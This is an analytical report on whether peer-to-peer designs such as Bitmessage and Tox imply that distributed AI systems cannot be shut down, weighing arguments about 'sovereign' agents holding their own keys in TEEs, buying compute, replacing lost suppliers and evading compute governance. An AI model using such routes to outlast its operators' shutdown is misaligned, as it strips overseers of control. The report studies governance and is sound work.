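# Do Bitmessage and Tox show that distributed AI cannot be shut down?

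## How Bitmessage and Tox work without a central server

Bitmessage and Tox are free systems for sending private messages over the internet. Email and most chat apps run on servers owned by a company, which can close an account, hand over records or shut down the whole service. Bitmessage and Tox instead run on their users' own computers, which find one another and carry the messages. Each of these computers is a *node* (or *peer*), an equal participant that both uses the service and helps provide it. A *serverless network* runs on its users' nodes and has no central machine that has to stay up.

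Some people reason that if nobody can turn off Bitmessage, nobody could turn off an AI system that ran on thousands of scattered machines.

However, "nobody can turn it off" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It may mean that *single-operator shutdown* is impossible, so that no one *operator* (a person or organisation that runs part of the system and can turn that part off) can end the whole system by its own decision. Or it may mean that the system would survive *coordinated suppression*, in which governments, hosting companies and software publishers work together to end or cripple it. A network that no operator can shut down alone may still be vulnerable to several operators acting together.

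Whether a network is still useful is a separate question from whether anyone has managed to shut it down. A messaging network with forty users left, or one so full of junk that real messages barely get through, is still technically running, but most people would have stopped using it.

Answering this report's question requires knowing what Bitmessage and Tox do, which is easiest to understand by following one message through each network.

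### A message through Bitmessage

In *Bitmessage*, Warren (2012) set out to make encrypted mail that people could use without understanding encryption, and that would hide both the content of messages and who was writing to whom. He borrowed much of the design from Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions pass from computer to computer until every computer on the network has them.

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob. Bob's program has already made him a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to him, but only the private key can decrypt it. His address is a *hash* of the public key, a short string that a fixed formula computes from the key and that, in practice, no other key will produce. It has about 36 characters and starts with "BM", which makes it clumsier than an email address, but Bob can still type it or turn it into a QR code.

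No registry issues these addresses. Bob's computer generates his without contacting anyone, and Schaub and Rossi's *Design and Analysis of an Improved BitMessage Anti-spam Mechanism* calls the system highly resilient for this reason. That is right for single operators, since no company can refuse Bob an address or take it back. But we can't infer much from this about what a group of states and network providers could do.

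Alice has Bob's fingerprint but needs his public key. Her program requests the key across the network, Bob's program sends it back, and Alice's program hashes it. If the hash matches the fingerprint in Bob's address, the key is his, no matter who passed it along.

Before Alice's computer can send the message, it must complete a *proof-of-work*, a calculation that is slow to do but quick to check. Her program hashes the message, joins a trial number to the result, hashes the pair twice more and reads the first eight bytes of the final hash as a number. If that number is above a target, the program tries the next trial number, and it continues until the result is at or below the target. A node that receives the message needs only a few hashes to check the answer, and it refuses to pass on a message that fails.

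Warren wanted a difficulty at which an average computer would need an average of four minutes to send a typical message. That delay is tolerable for someone who writes a few messages a day, but sending a million advertisements from the same computer would take about seven and a half years.

The price has changed since. PyBitmessage's *Proof of work*, part of the documentation for the original Bitmessage program, gives a target from which the average number of tries follows:

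tries = N × (L + E) × (1 + T / 65,536)

Here L is the length of the message in bytes and T is the time, in seconds, for which the network is to keep it. N and E are constants with a minimum of 1,000 each, and the owner of an address can raise them to make strangers do more computation. A message therefore takes more computation to send if it is longer or if the network is to keep it for longer.

Schaub and Rossi assumed that a desktop PC can make about 5 million tries a second and a phone about half a million. By the formula, a 5,000-byte email with a lifetime of one day needs about 14 million tries, which takes about three seconds on the PC and nearly half a minute on the phone. Both times are far below four minutes. The gap between them is a weakness of the scheme, because the work delays people with the weakest machines the most and hardly slows a spammer with a good graphics card.

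After completing the proof of work, Alice's node sends its peers the message's hash. Any peer that doesn't yet have the message requests the full text and then offers it to its own peers in the same way, so every node soon has a copy. Each node tries to decrypt the message with every private key it holds. This fails on nearly every node, which stores the message still encrypted, but succeeds on Bob's. An eavesdropper watching the traffic learns very little, because Bob's node receives the same message as every other node.

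Bob's program then sends an acknowledgement. In the current protocol, Alice's program prepares this in advance, completes its proof-of-work, and includes it in the original message, so Bob's program only has to send it. The acknowledgement spreads from node to node like any other message until it reaches Alice.

In Warren's design, every node keeps every message for two days and then deletes it, so Bob can still receive Alice's message if his computer is off when she sends it. If he reconnects within that time, his node gets a list of recent messages from any peer and downloads the ones it lacks. If he stays away longer, Alice's program receives no acknowledgement and sends the message again after a further two days, with a new timestamp and a new proof-of-work. It keeps resending the message forever, at ever longer intervals. Warren noted that, in the worst case, a user who has been offline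 for n days must therefore stay connected for another n days to collect everything.

A later version of the protocol, which nodes had to support from November 2014, replaced the fixed two days with a separate expiry time for each message. PyBitmessage's *Protocol specification* limits that time to 28 days ahead.

Every node stores the same messages and does the same job, so shutting one down removes only one copy out of many. Bob can still collect his messages from any of the other nodes.

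This requires every node to carry every message, which becomes unworkable as the network grows. Warren proposed splitting a busy network into *streams*, groups of nodes that exchange messages only among themselves. The streams form a tree. Stream 1 is the root, and any stream n has two children, numbered 2n and 2n + 1, so stream 1 leads to streams 2 and 3, and stream 3 leads to streams 6 and 7. Each address includes its stream number. If Bob's address is in stream 6 and Alice's node knows no peers there, it connects to a peer in stream 1, downloads a list of peers in stream 3, connects to one of those, and gets a list of peers in stream 6. It then sends her message to stream 6 and can disconnect once the acknowledgement arrives. Her node saves the peers' addresses so that it can connect to stream 6 directly the next time she writes to Bob.

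Streams limit the load from honest users but do less about hostile ones, so a network that floods every message to every node is comparatively easy to clog, even though it is hard to switch off. Schaub and Rossi assume that a spammer's machine makes 30 million tries a second. By the formula above, that machine could keep around 1.6 million 200-byte messages alive at once if it gave them the longest lifetime the protocol now allows. Every node in the stream would have to store each message, check it and try to decrypt it. Schaub and Rossi proposed making long lifetimes require disproportionately more computation, which by their calculation would roughly halve the junk and leave ordinary users no worse off. The attacker could still keep about 800,000 messages alive without any authority over anyone else's machine.

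### A contact through Tox

Unlike Bitmessage, Tox sends each message, whether text, voice, video or a file, only to its recipient. The hard part is finding the recipient, because there is no central list of users and their internet addresses keep changing.

The protocol's specification comes from TokTok, a project that develops Tox. As in Bitmessage, a user's identity is a pair of keys made on the user's own computer. Bob gives his friends his Tox ID, a string of 76 characters that contains his public key, a short number he can change to stop unwanted friend requests, and a checksum to catch typing errors. He has to get this string to Alice by some other route, such as email or a piece of paper. If an impostor swaps it for another, Alice will end up talking to the impostor, and she and Bob have to guard against that themselves.

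When Alice starts Tox for the first time, her program has no record of any other node, so it finds the network by contacting a *bootstrap node*, which has a published address. Bootstrap nodes are ordinary Tox nodes except that they keep the same network key when they restart, so that the published address stays valid. Anyone can run one, and TokTok stresses that users don't need to trust it. It introduces Alice's node to others and has no control over her node after that.

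From there her node joins the *distributed hash table* (DHT), a directory split over many nodes, none of which has the full list. Each node lists many of the nodes "close" to it and a few that are further away. Every node also makes a second, temporary pair of keys for the directory, which it replaces at each restart. The distance between two nodes is the XOR of their temporary public keys, so it has nothing to do with geography. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

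The specification has a small example with three nodes whose keys are 2, 5 and 6, or 010, 101 and 110 in binary. Real keys are 256 binary digits long.

- 2 XOR 5 is 111, or 7.
- 2 XOR 6 is 100, or 4.
- 5 XOR 6 is 011, or 3.

So node 6 is the nearest neighbour of both node 2 and node 5. By subtraction, node 2 would be closer to node 5 (three away) than to node 6 (four away). This difference doesn't matter, because the directory only needs every node to measure distance by the same rule, without consulting a central authority.

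The rule makes searching simple. To find the node with a certain key, Alice's node queries a node it already knows, which returns the four nodes on its lists closest to that key. Her node then queries those four, and repeats the process until the answers contain no closer nodes. By then it has reached the target's neighbours, which know the target's internet address if it is online. In the example, if node 2 knows only node 6, it can find node 5 with a single query.

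The directory also repairs itself within a few minutes when a machine disappears, whether its owner switched it off or the police seized it. Every node checks the nodes on its lists once a minute. In the main Tox library, a node that hasn't responded for 122 seconds counts as bad and can be replaced by another.

Alice knows Bob's permanent key from his Tox ID, but the directory uses temporary keys. Tox deliberately keeps the two separate so that a stranger who has seen Bob's Tox ID can't use it to look up his internet address. So that Alice can still find him, Bob's node leaves a notice under his permanent key with the nodes whose temporary keys are closest to that key. It sends the notice through a chain of three other nodes, with a layer of encryption for each. This arrangement, called *onion routing*, hides the notice's origin from the nodes that store it.

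Alice's node searches the same neighbourhood through its own chain and finds a node that holds Bob's notice. That node forwards Bob an encrypted packet containing Alice's temporary key. Bob's node, which has Alice on its contact list, searches for her in the same way. Notices expire after five minutes unless their owner renews them, so other nodes soon stop finding a user who has gone offline.

Once each side has the other's temporary key, the directory supplies the internet addresses and the two nodes try to connect directly. Home routers often block this, because many discard incoming data from any address their users haven't contacted first. Tox gets round this by *hole punching*, in which both nodes send packets to each other, so each router lets the other side's packets in because its own user has already sent some out. Some routers use a different port number (roughly, an extension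 number) for every outside address, so Tox has to guess the port, trying up to 48 every three seconds at first.

If that fails too, or if a firewall blocks the type of traffic that Tox normally uses, the two sides communicate through a relay, a machine that both can reach and that passes encrypted packets between them without being able to read them. A Tox program routinely connects to three relays. It sends data to a given contact through one of them and switches to another if the first stops working. Any user can run a relay, but TokTok notes that relays typically run on server machines, so Tox does make limited use of servers.

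Tox sends messages only to the recipient, so no other node stores them for later. Alice and Bob must therefore be online at the same time, and the Tox wiki's *Troubleshooting* page warns that this applies even to the friend request that starts a contact. Many Tox programs keep an unsent message on Alice's computer until Bob comes online, but nothing arrives if she shuts hers down before he starts his. The wiki's *Offline Messaging* page lists some workarounds, most of which need an extra computer left running to pass messages on. The page says that one of them, which relies on "supernodes" to deliver messages for absent users, compromises on decentralisation. That seems fair, since a computer has to stay on to hold the messages, and its owner becomes a small operator.

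The direct connection also reduces privacy. According to Tox's *FAQ*, Tox does not hide a user's internet address from that user's contacts, although people can hide it by running Tox through the anonymity network Tor. Outsiders who watch the traffic may also be able to tell that two addresses are in touch. Bitmessage hides its users far better in this respect, but it does so by sending every message to everyone.

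### What the designs remove and what they leave

Bitmessage and Tox work differently, but neither has a central account list or the central server that gives a messaging company its power by storing or routing everyone's messages. No single operator can therefore shut down either network by closing a central server. If Warren had unplugged his own computer the day after releasing Bitmessage, the network would have lost only one node.

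Users still can't supply some things for themselves, including the address of a first peer. Warren's paper explains how nodes that already know some peers find more, but not how a newcomer finds the first. In a surviving copy of an early version of PyBitmessage, the file *defaultKnownNodes.py* has five internet addresses written into it, all for stream 1. A newcomer could join the network by connecting to any of the five. Under the later protocol, two nodes that connect send each other up to 1,000 more addresses.

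The Tox wiki's *Technical FAQ* says that Tox does not rely on central servers, but that a program will in some situations use a central node to get onto the network. TokTok says that joining requires a connection to a well-known node. The project's own documents differ here because the answer depends on whether the user is new. A newcomer normally needs a bootstrap node, while a returning user's program can reconnect to nodes it saved last time or find other copies of Tox on the same local network. If every published bootstrap node disappeared, users who were already connected could keep talking, but most newcomers could not join until someone sent them a working address.

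Users also depend on *client software*, the program that a participant runs to join the network. Tox splits this into a core library, which handles messages and encryption, and separate programs such as qTox and Toxic, which provide the user interface. Even without a central server, developers still have to write, fix and publish this software. Warren, for example, expected to adjust the difficulty of Bitmessage's proof-of-work by releasing new software.

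Bitmessage and Tox also depend on an internet connection, which nearly every user rents from a company that the state can give orders to. Almost the only exception is that two Tox users in one building can find each other over the local network.

First-contact addresses, client software and internet access are all *control points*, parts of a system whose holder can stop, limit or change what it does. No single holder seems able to shut down either network, because anyone can run a bootstrap node or publish another client. It is harder to tell from the designs whether several holders could do so together, and the designers don't claim to have settled the question. In his paper, Warren promises privacy from spies, spammers and untrustworthy certificate authorities (the firms that vouch for websites). Tox does list resilience among its goals, including resistance to "basic" attacks that try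 to overwhelm the network, but the section of its specification on which attackers it should withstand contains only a note to define them later.

### The AI terms

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called *inference*, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it.

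Many developers keep the weights of their best models on machines they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Such a developer is the model's operator and can cut off everyone's access in an afternoon. With an *open-weight model*, the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and there may be copies on thousands of computers it doesn't know about. In a distributed AI system, many people's nodes would serve one model to anyone, with either a full copy of the weights on every node or a part of the model on each.

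An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it act as well as answer. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes (such as running code, sending an email or renting a server), returns the result to the model and repeats the process. This matters for shutdown because a chatbot stops if it loses its computer, but an agent with money and passwords might, in principle, arrange for another one.

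A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Outsiders can also verify what code it is running. A program could use a TEE to keep its keys secret on someone else's computer, but the owner could still switch the computer off.

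## The case that no single operator could shut down a distributed AI system

The argument from Bitmessage and Tox to AI has four steps:

1. A serverless network outlives any one of its participants, including the person who started it.
2. It does so because none of the functions it needs depends on a single party.
3. Open-weight models, together with rented or volunteered hardware, let people build an AI system in which no function depends on a single party either.
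4. So an AI system built that way would outlive any one of its participants.

Taken literally, the conclusion rules out only shutdown by a single operator. It does not rule out coordinated suppression, and it does not cover the chatbots that developers run themselves.

The step from 3 to 4 is almost true by definition, because if no function depends on a single party, removing any one party leaves every function in place. Premises 1 and 2 are evidence that people can build such a system in practice and that it lasts. Premise 3 introduces AI, and the argument depends mostly on it.

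### The "darknet" of 2002

The reasoning is older than Bitmessage. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers examined whether the music and film industries could ever stop people from copying files. They used "darknet" for all the networks and habits by which people share digital files, from internet services to discs passed around a school. They assumed that some users will always manage to copy anything sold to a mass market, that people will copy things if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. If so, once a single copy leaks, everyone who wants the file can eventually get it from somebody who has it.

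They then treated lawsuits as technical failures and considered what happens to the network when particular nodes or links fail. File sharing needs a way to add files, a way to transmit them, devices to play them, a search tool and storage. Most attempts to stop it try to remove at least one of these, which is much easier if a single party provides it.

The early history of online music sharing fits this argument. The first big collections of pirated music sat on central servers, and most disappeared soon after copyright holders sent threatening letters. Napster, which began in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept the searchable index on its own machines. A court ordered it to block certain searches and then to police the whole network, and its users left as the catalogue shrank. Gnutella spread the index over the users' computers as well. A newcomer needed only the address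 of one or a few participants to join, and anyone could write a program that connected to the network. No company ran Gnutella, so copyright holders had no equivalent of Napster to sue.

Biddle and colleagues concluded that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle". *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a news report from the time, summarized their view that methods for shutting down the darknet would probably not work.

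Their paper is more mixed than that. Most Gnutella users downloaded files without sharing any, so a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the content, and lawyers could identify the owners of those machines by their internet addresses. They expected networks with a global index to keep suffering severe legal setbacks. If those networks closed, they thought groups of friends would keep copying files, and popular files would still spread widely because the groups' memberships overlapped. They thought nobody could stamp out copying, which is a much safer prediction than that any particular network would survive.

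Someone who has downloaded a song can play it without further help from the network. Model weights are files too, so the darknet argument applies to them quite directly. An AI service, however, has to keep computing answers on somebody's hardware, and the 2002 paper gives much less reason to expect this to continue.

### Programs that their authors cannot recall

Blockchains extended the idea from files to running programs. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers each keep and check. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, can hold programs, known as *smart contracts*. Each computer runs the program and checks the result for itself, so the program keeps running if any one computer disappears. Hu and Rong (2026) explain in *Sovereign Agents* that even the person who deployed a contract cannot change or stop it unless its code gives someone that power.

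The best-known test was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and began to drain its money, and no operator could switch it off. Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that stopping this one program took a contested *hard fork* of the entire network. A hard fork changes a blockchain's rules in a way that the old software does not accept, so it works only if enough people who run nodes install new software.

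No single party could stop The DAO, which supports the argument, but people did stop it by acting together. They had to change the whole network to deal with one program, and some of them objected. Believers in unstoppable software can fairly say that a community won't do this often.

Tornado Cash, a later example, is a set of Ethereum contracts that pools cryptocurrency from many users and pays it out again, hiding who sent money to whom. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call this an *incapacitation gap*, meaning that the authorities can find and punish someone responsible without stopping the system. They also cite Cristodaro and colleagues, who found that sanctions sharply cut the amount of money passing through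 Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied.

An AI model can't easily get this kind of protection, because a large model needs far more computing power than a contract, which is a small program that every node can run. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports one developer's view that AI agents cannot run on a blockchain at all and that the only workable solution is a TEE, the sealed area of a processor. But the machine's owner can still switch it off, and the agent continues only if another copy can start somewhere else.

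### Agents that hold their own keys

The "sovereign" agents in the 2026 papers combine these parts. The agent's program starts inside a TEE and creates the private key to its own cryptocurrency wallet there. The key never leaves the TEE, so the person who launched the agent can't take or spend its money. The agent earns money, for instance by trading or by selling a digital token it issues, and spends it on computing power from an open marketplace, where anyone can rent out hardware or pay to use it.

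Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean that in practice no single party can override the system's continued existence. They distinguish this from autonomy. An agent on a company's cloud servers may make all its own decisions, but the company can still shut it down. A program that follows a few rigid rules may be very hard to stop if it runs on the right infrastructure. Sovereignty depends on *infrastructural hardness*, meaning how well the infrastructure resists intervention by one party. Hardness increases if more machines in more places do the work, if the agent alone holds its keys, if changing the rules takes wide agreement and if no single provider is essential to its funding.

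Their examples vary widely in how hard they are to shut down. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own Twitter account, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans launched a token that was briefly worth $1 billion. Twitter could still have suspended the account. Spore.fun is near the hard end of the range. Its agents keep their keys in trusted execution environments (TEEs), issue tokens to pay for their computing and create new agents, with five generations so far. According to Hu and Rong, even the people who deployed these agents cannot terminate them.

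A Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This doesn't quite contradict Hu and Rong, because the rule is automatic and no person has to make the decision. But Spore.fun's agents still run on servers that can stop them, under conditions their builders chose. Another interviewee said that most of today's agents collapse if someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to other companies' services.

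The best evidence for premise 3 comes from the parts now available, more than from any existing agent. Hu and Rong go through these parts in their paper on governance. People have copied and modified open-weight models far beyond their developers' control. A 27-billion-parameter model can run on a Mac Mini when compressed. Anyone can copy the software that turns a model into an agent and change it within hours. Even training, which used to require a large company's data centre, has begun to spread out. A project called Covenant-72B trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet, using the machines of participants who did not need to trust one another.

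They infer from this that no part has to be fully decentralised, and argue that partial decentralisation in several places adds up to a system that no single intervention can govern. This is hard to reconcile with another paper by the same two authors. *Sovereign Agents* says that an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer of the technology beneath it. The second claim seems right from an engineering standpoint, at least for anyone who has to keep such a system running.

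Nodes can replace one another only if they do the same job, and each layer does a different job. Spare copies of the weights, for example, don't help an agent that has no hardware to run them on. If even one layer has a single supplier, that supplier can stop the agent, even if the other layers are widely distributed.

The best reply is that suppliers are replaceable. Hu and Rong note that an agent on an ordinary cloud service could move to home hardware or an open marketplace once the authorities put pressure on its host, so the alternative only has to be available at that point. The strongest version of premise 3 is probably that, for every function, another supplier is available when the current one withdraws. Somebody, or the agent itself, still has to make the move in time. A wallet alone isn't enough, because whoever runs an agent's servers may still be able to shut them down, as the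 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes.

### Those who welcome the conclusion

Many of the people building these agents make them hard to shut down on purpose. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying them and studied ten recorded talks, and found that the main motive was distrust of whoever would otherwise be in charge. A fund's founder who holds the keys can sell everything and disappear, but investors don't have to worry about that if the agent holds the keys instead. Some interviewees objected more broadly to centralised systems because these concentrate power, and liked that no single entity could edit or manipulate an agent once it was running.

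Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm that serves investors, makes the political case through an imagined ban. In its scenario, written around June 2026 and set that October, the Chinese developer Z.ai releases an open-weight model called GLM-6 that matches the best American ones. The US government bans Z.ai from supplying it to Americans. The big cloud companies refuse to host it, and Hugging Face, a major site for downloading models, eventually removes it. By then thousands of copies exist, and decentralised networks serve the model to anyone who wants it. In the scenario, these networks have no central authority that the government could order to stop, and removing any one node would not bring them down.

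This is an advocate's account of what would happen, not evidence that it would. The author discloses holding tokens in some of the projects the article covers, and calls decentralised inference "really hard". Even in the story, the ban works on nearly every well-known company. The article claims only that determined users would have something left, which is much weaker than saying the ban would fail.

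An essay published by O'Reilly describes a similar worry among countries that want to stay connected to the global AI industry while building enough capacity of their own that no single supplier can cut them off. A country can guard against that by keeping its own copy of a model in its own data centres. As the operator, it could still turn the system off whenever it liked, so protection against concentrated power doesn't always require AI that nobody can stop.

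*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a fictional system in which a person's will becomes an AI agent after death and carries out the person's wishes indefinitely, with no custodian able to overrule it. Today the dead must rely on the living, who may refuse. Kafka, for example, trusted Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published *The Trial*. Hu and Long leave open whether removing that human discretion would be good.

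### Those who accept it as a warning

Hu and Rong reach the same conclusion but see it as a problem. They argue that AI law assumes there is someone to give orders to and that the orders will work, and that both assumptions can fail for decentralised AI. They take the term "No-Off Problem" from Long (2024), who used it to mean that no single party can halt a model that many people have trained together. They propose building limits into the underlying networks, because punishing individuals may come too late to matter.

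Hu and Fangting go further in a piece of speculative design. They write that an agent of this kind can't die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by putting money in its wallet. If its owner dies, the agent may keep trading with nobody responsible for it. They call such agents feral. They still expect some control to remain, because websites could delist an agent and the issuers of some digital currencies could freeze its money.

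Several of these warnings are forecasts. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* predicts agents whose weights sit in no single place where a human could shut them down, but concedes that the rogue OpenAI agents it discusses did not try to copy their weights or find other hardware. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls self-sustaining agents a near-term possibility.

The agreement between enthusiasts and worriers is also weaker evidence than it appears. Five of the works discussed here share an author, Botao Amber Hu, and Spore.fun comes up repeatedly in them. Advocates have a reason to exaggerate how hard their systems are to stop, because that difficulty is a selling point.

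### What an opponent has to deny

An opponent can dispute the evidence from existing networks by denying that they remain something people would want to use after their operators are gone (premise 1), or that they depend on no irreplaceable party (premise 2). Bootstrap nodes and client software are the obvious places to look for weaknesses.

Denying premise 3 would weaken the argument more. An opponent would need to find only one function of a distributed AI system that a single party controls and nobody else can take over in time, which might be the weights, hardware, software, directory, keys or money. An opponent could also argue that a model is too large and too slow to spread over scattered machines the way a message is.

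Someone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion, but can still deny that it matters much. No single operator could shut down The DAO either, but the people who ran Ethereum's nodes stopped it together.

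## The case that operators and regulators keep control

Someone who expects AI to remain controllable can object to this argument in a strong form or a modest one.

The strong form of this objection is that premise 3 is false, and people cannot build an AI system in which no function depends on a single party. Anyone with an ordinary computer can run a Bitmessage node, but an AI system needs scarce chips, very large files and a steady supply of money. According to this objection, somebody can therefore always withhold something essential.

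The modest form of the argument is that all three premises are true but show little. No single operator can shut down a well-distributed system, but governments seldom depend on a single operator. They pressure internet providers, banks, hosting companies and shops at once. If this usually works, a system with no off switch may still be unable to keep running against a government's wishes.

Legal scholars developed the modest form of this argument about twenty years ago, when writing about the internet. The strong form draws mostly on recent work about AI chips.

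### Points of control on the internet

During the 1990s many enthusiasts expected the internet to escape government altogether. John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) said governments had "no sovereignty" there. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, predicted instead that "control will trump anarchy", and looked for the places where control could be exerted.

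He traced data from its source, such as a website or a person sharing songs, to the source's internet service provider (ISP). From there, it crosses the large networks in the middle of the internet to the requester's ISP, and then reaches the requester's computer. A government can try to step in at any of these five stages.

The source is usually the party most clearly breaking the law, but may be anonymous, abroad or one of millions. The source's ISP is easier to find but may also be abroad, and customers rejected by mainstream ISPs can move to obscure ones, as spammers do. Filters on the recipient's own computer work only if its owner installs them. Zittrain thought the recipient's ISP was the most promising target and perhaps the most neglected. It is local, so the government can reach its equipment and money, and a few big firms serve most people. In 2000 the ten largest ISPs had about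 two-thirds of the American market.

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required ISPs to block child pornography within five business days of a notice from the state's attorney general, or face criminal penalties. WorldCom, a large ISP, refused to act on informal notices, so the attorney general obtained a court order covering five sites. WorldCom said it had no way to block the sites only for Pennsylvanians, so it blocked them for all its customers. One of the sites was on a Spanish host that carried many people's pages, and blocking the host's address would have cut off all of them. WorldCom avoided this by persuading the host to remove the page.

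Zittrain expected the law to face constitutional problems, and a federal court did strike it down, according to beSpacific's *Regulating Internet Content*. But he also thought engineers and legislators could fix many of its flaws, and he noted that China and Saudi Arabia already filtered the internet nationwide.

ISPs can restrict a serverless network's traffic even though a blocklist works poorly against it. A website has only one address or a few to block, while a serverless network has one for every node, and home users' addresses often change. When copyright holders asked American universities to prevent peer-to-peer file sharing on their networks, most refused. In the same week that it sent its refusal, at least one of them limited most outgoing traffic from its dormitories to save bandwidth, which reduced file sharing without anyone having to identify songs or students.

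According to Movius's (2007) summary, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* that national governments still exert control over the internet through coercion and local intermediaries. Even when a government cannot reach a foreign wrongdoer, it can often reach the search engine, card company or ISP that connects him to its citizens.

One of Goldsmith and Wu's examples is Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, six miles from Britain. *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), Kerr's review of their book, describes an attempt to make Sealand a haven for companies that wanted to keep their data away from governments. The attempt failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies that based their services there. Goldsmith and Wu accept that users can get round controls on intermediaries, but think that most won't.

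Kerr agreed that the book refuted the idea that law can't reach the internet, but thought that its authors had picked their examples carefully. He listed nine on the other side. Peer-to-peer networks remained very popular despite the copyright owners' lawsuits, for instance, and about two thousand gambling sites took some $6 billion from Americans although every state banned online gambling. In his view, whether a law works online depends on four things:

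- whom it regulates, since businesses are easier to find and to sue than individuals, and the general public is easier to influence than dedicated lawbreakers;
- how much compliance it needs to achieve its aim;
- which side is ahead in the technical contest at the time;
- which enforcement measures the government can afford, both financially and politically.

How much compliance a government needs matters most for distributed AI. A government that wants to keep a banned model out of ordinary offices needs only modest compliance, and pressure on the big cloud companies might be enough. If it fears what a determined group could do with a single copy, it needs near-perfect compliance from the people who are hardest to regulate. The modest objection is therefore convincing for services with millions of users but much weaker for the last few copies.

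Governing through intermediaries also makes it harder to hold the government to account. Zittrain worried that sites would disappear after an informal government request that users would never learn about. In *Orwell's Armchair*, Bambauer (2012) argued that even open censorship by statute is preferable to the indirect methods American governments increasingly use.

### Four properties of AI chips

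The strong form of the argument requires something that AI depends on and messaging doesn't, and the best candidate is computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI by governing its chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and while one person is using that capacity, no one else can.

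One argument that regulators can keep control is that AI compute is governable, partly because it is *detectable*, *excludable* and *quantifiable*. A large AI cluster is detectable because it has tens of thousands of chips, needs permits and cooling, and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory, which lets a regulator write rules with numerical thresholds.

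The last property is *supply chain concentration*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using circuit-printing machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could make. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chip design. New competitors can't appear quickly, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

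These properties are strongest for large-scale uses of AI. Serving a popular model to thousands of users takes thousands of chips in specialized data centres, and a government can find those data centres and order their owners to stop. A single copy might need only a few dozen chips, or far fewer if it is compressed. Sastry and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to detect where such copies are running. They consider regulating every copy neither feasible nor desirable, and recommend leaving consumer hardware alone as far as possible.

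The four properties also support the strong objection less than they seem to. TSMC and Nvidia can withhold next year's chips, but they could stop chips already in use only if those chips had a remote off switch, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as a possible policy. The owner of a chip can stop only that chip. So if a system runs on hardware with many owners, shutting it down requires many of them to act, or a state that can order them to. Such coordinated suppression supports the modest objection. To support the strong one, an opponent would have to show that a particular system depends on a single party, for hardware or for something else.

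### Later work by authors and critics

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) still hold that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely. Egan also contributed to the 2024 paper. Running the model at scale takes specialized hardware that most people can't afford, which gives governments a place to intervene. But the three researchers concede that a true peer-to-peer network might train or run models with no obvious point of intervention.

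They knew of no training project that had fully achieved this by mid-2025. In most networks, a single server still combined the work of all the machines, one organization still assigned the tasks and monitored the machines, or both. Either arrangement provides the single party that the strong objection requires, however many volunteers supply the chips.

By then, the models that start-ups had trained across continents had about 10 billion parameters and scored worse than other models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues are cautious about reading much into this, because the builders mainly wanted to show that such training was possible. The Covenant-72B project has since trained a model about seven times as large.

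Mueller makes the most sweeping criticism. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This overstates what Sastry and colleagues propose, which is to regulate only industrial-scale AI hardware. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the narrower concern that, if distributed training keeps growing, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

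Other critics object that the rules concentrate on training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the computing used to train a model but none for the computing used to run it. The American reporting rule, which the government has since revoked, did the same. Ansari also cites Alexander, who argues that open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete, because people no longer have to go through a few cloud companies to use a capable model.

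Ansari's own survey of ways to govern inference found none adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. That finding doesn't help volunteers much, because a state has its own territory, police and data centres, while volunteers run their machines in countries whose governments can give them orders.

### Replacing a lost part

People who think distributed AI cannot be shut down can answer most of this by pointing out again that suppliers are replaceable. In their view, an opponent who finds a weak point has only identified what will be repaired next.

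The history of the internet gives this reply some support. When mainstream ISPs drove an activity away, it often reappeared on obscure hosts that, as Zittrain noted, users could still reach with one click. Users could also get around blocks by sending their traffic through another computer.

Replacement, though, takes time, loses users and lowers quality. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to estimate that developers could evade training thresholds by spreading the work over many small sites, but at about three times the cost and with efficiency falling at larger scales. Rahman recommended countermeasures such as chip tracking. Both sides can cite this result, since the simulated evasion works but is expensive.

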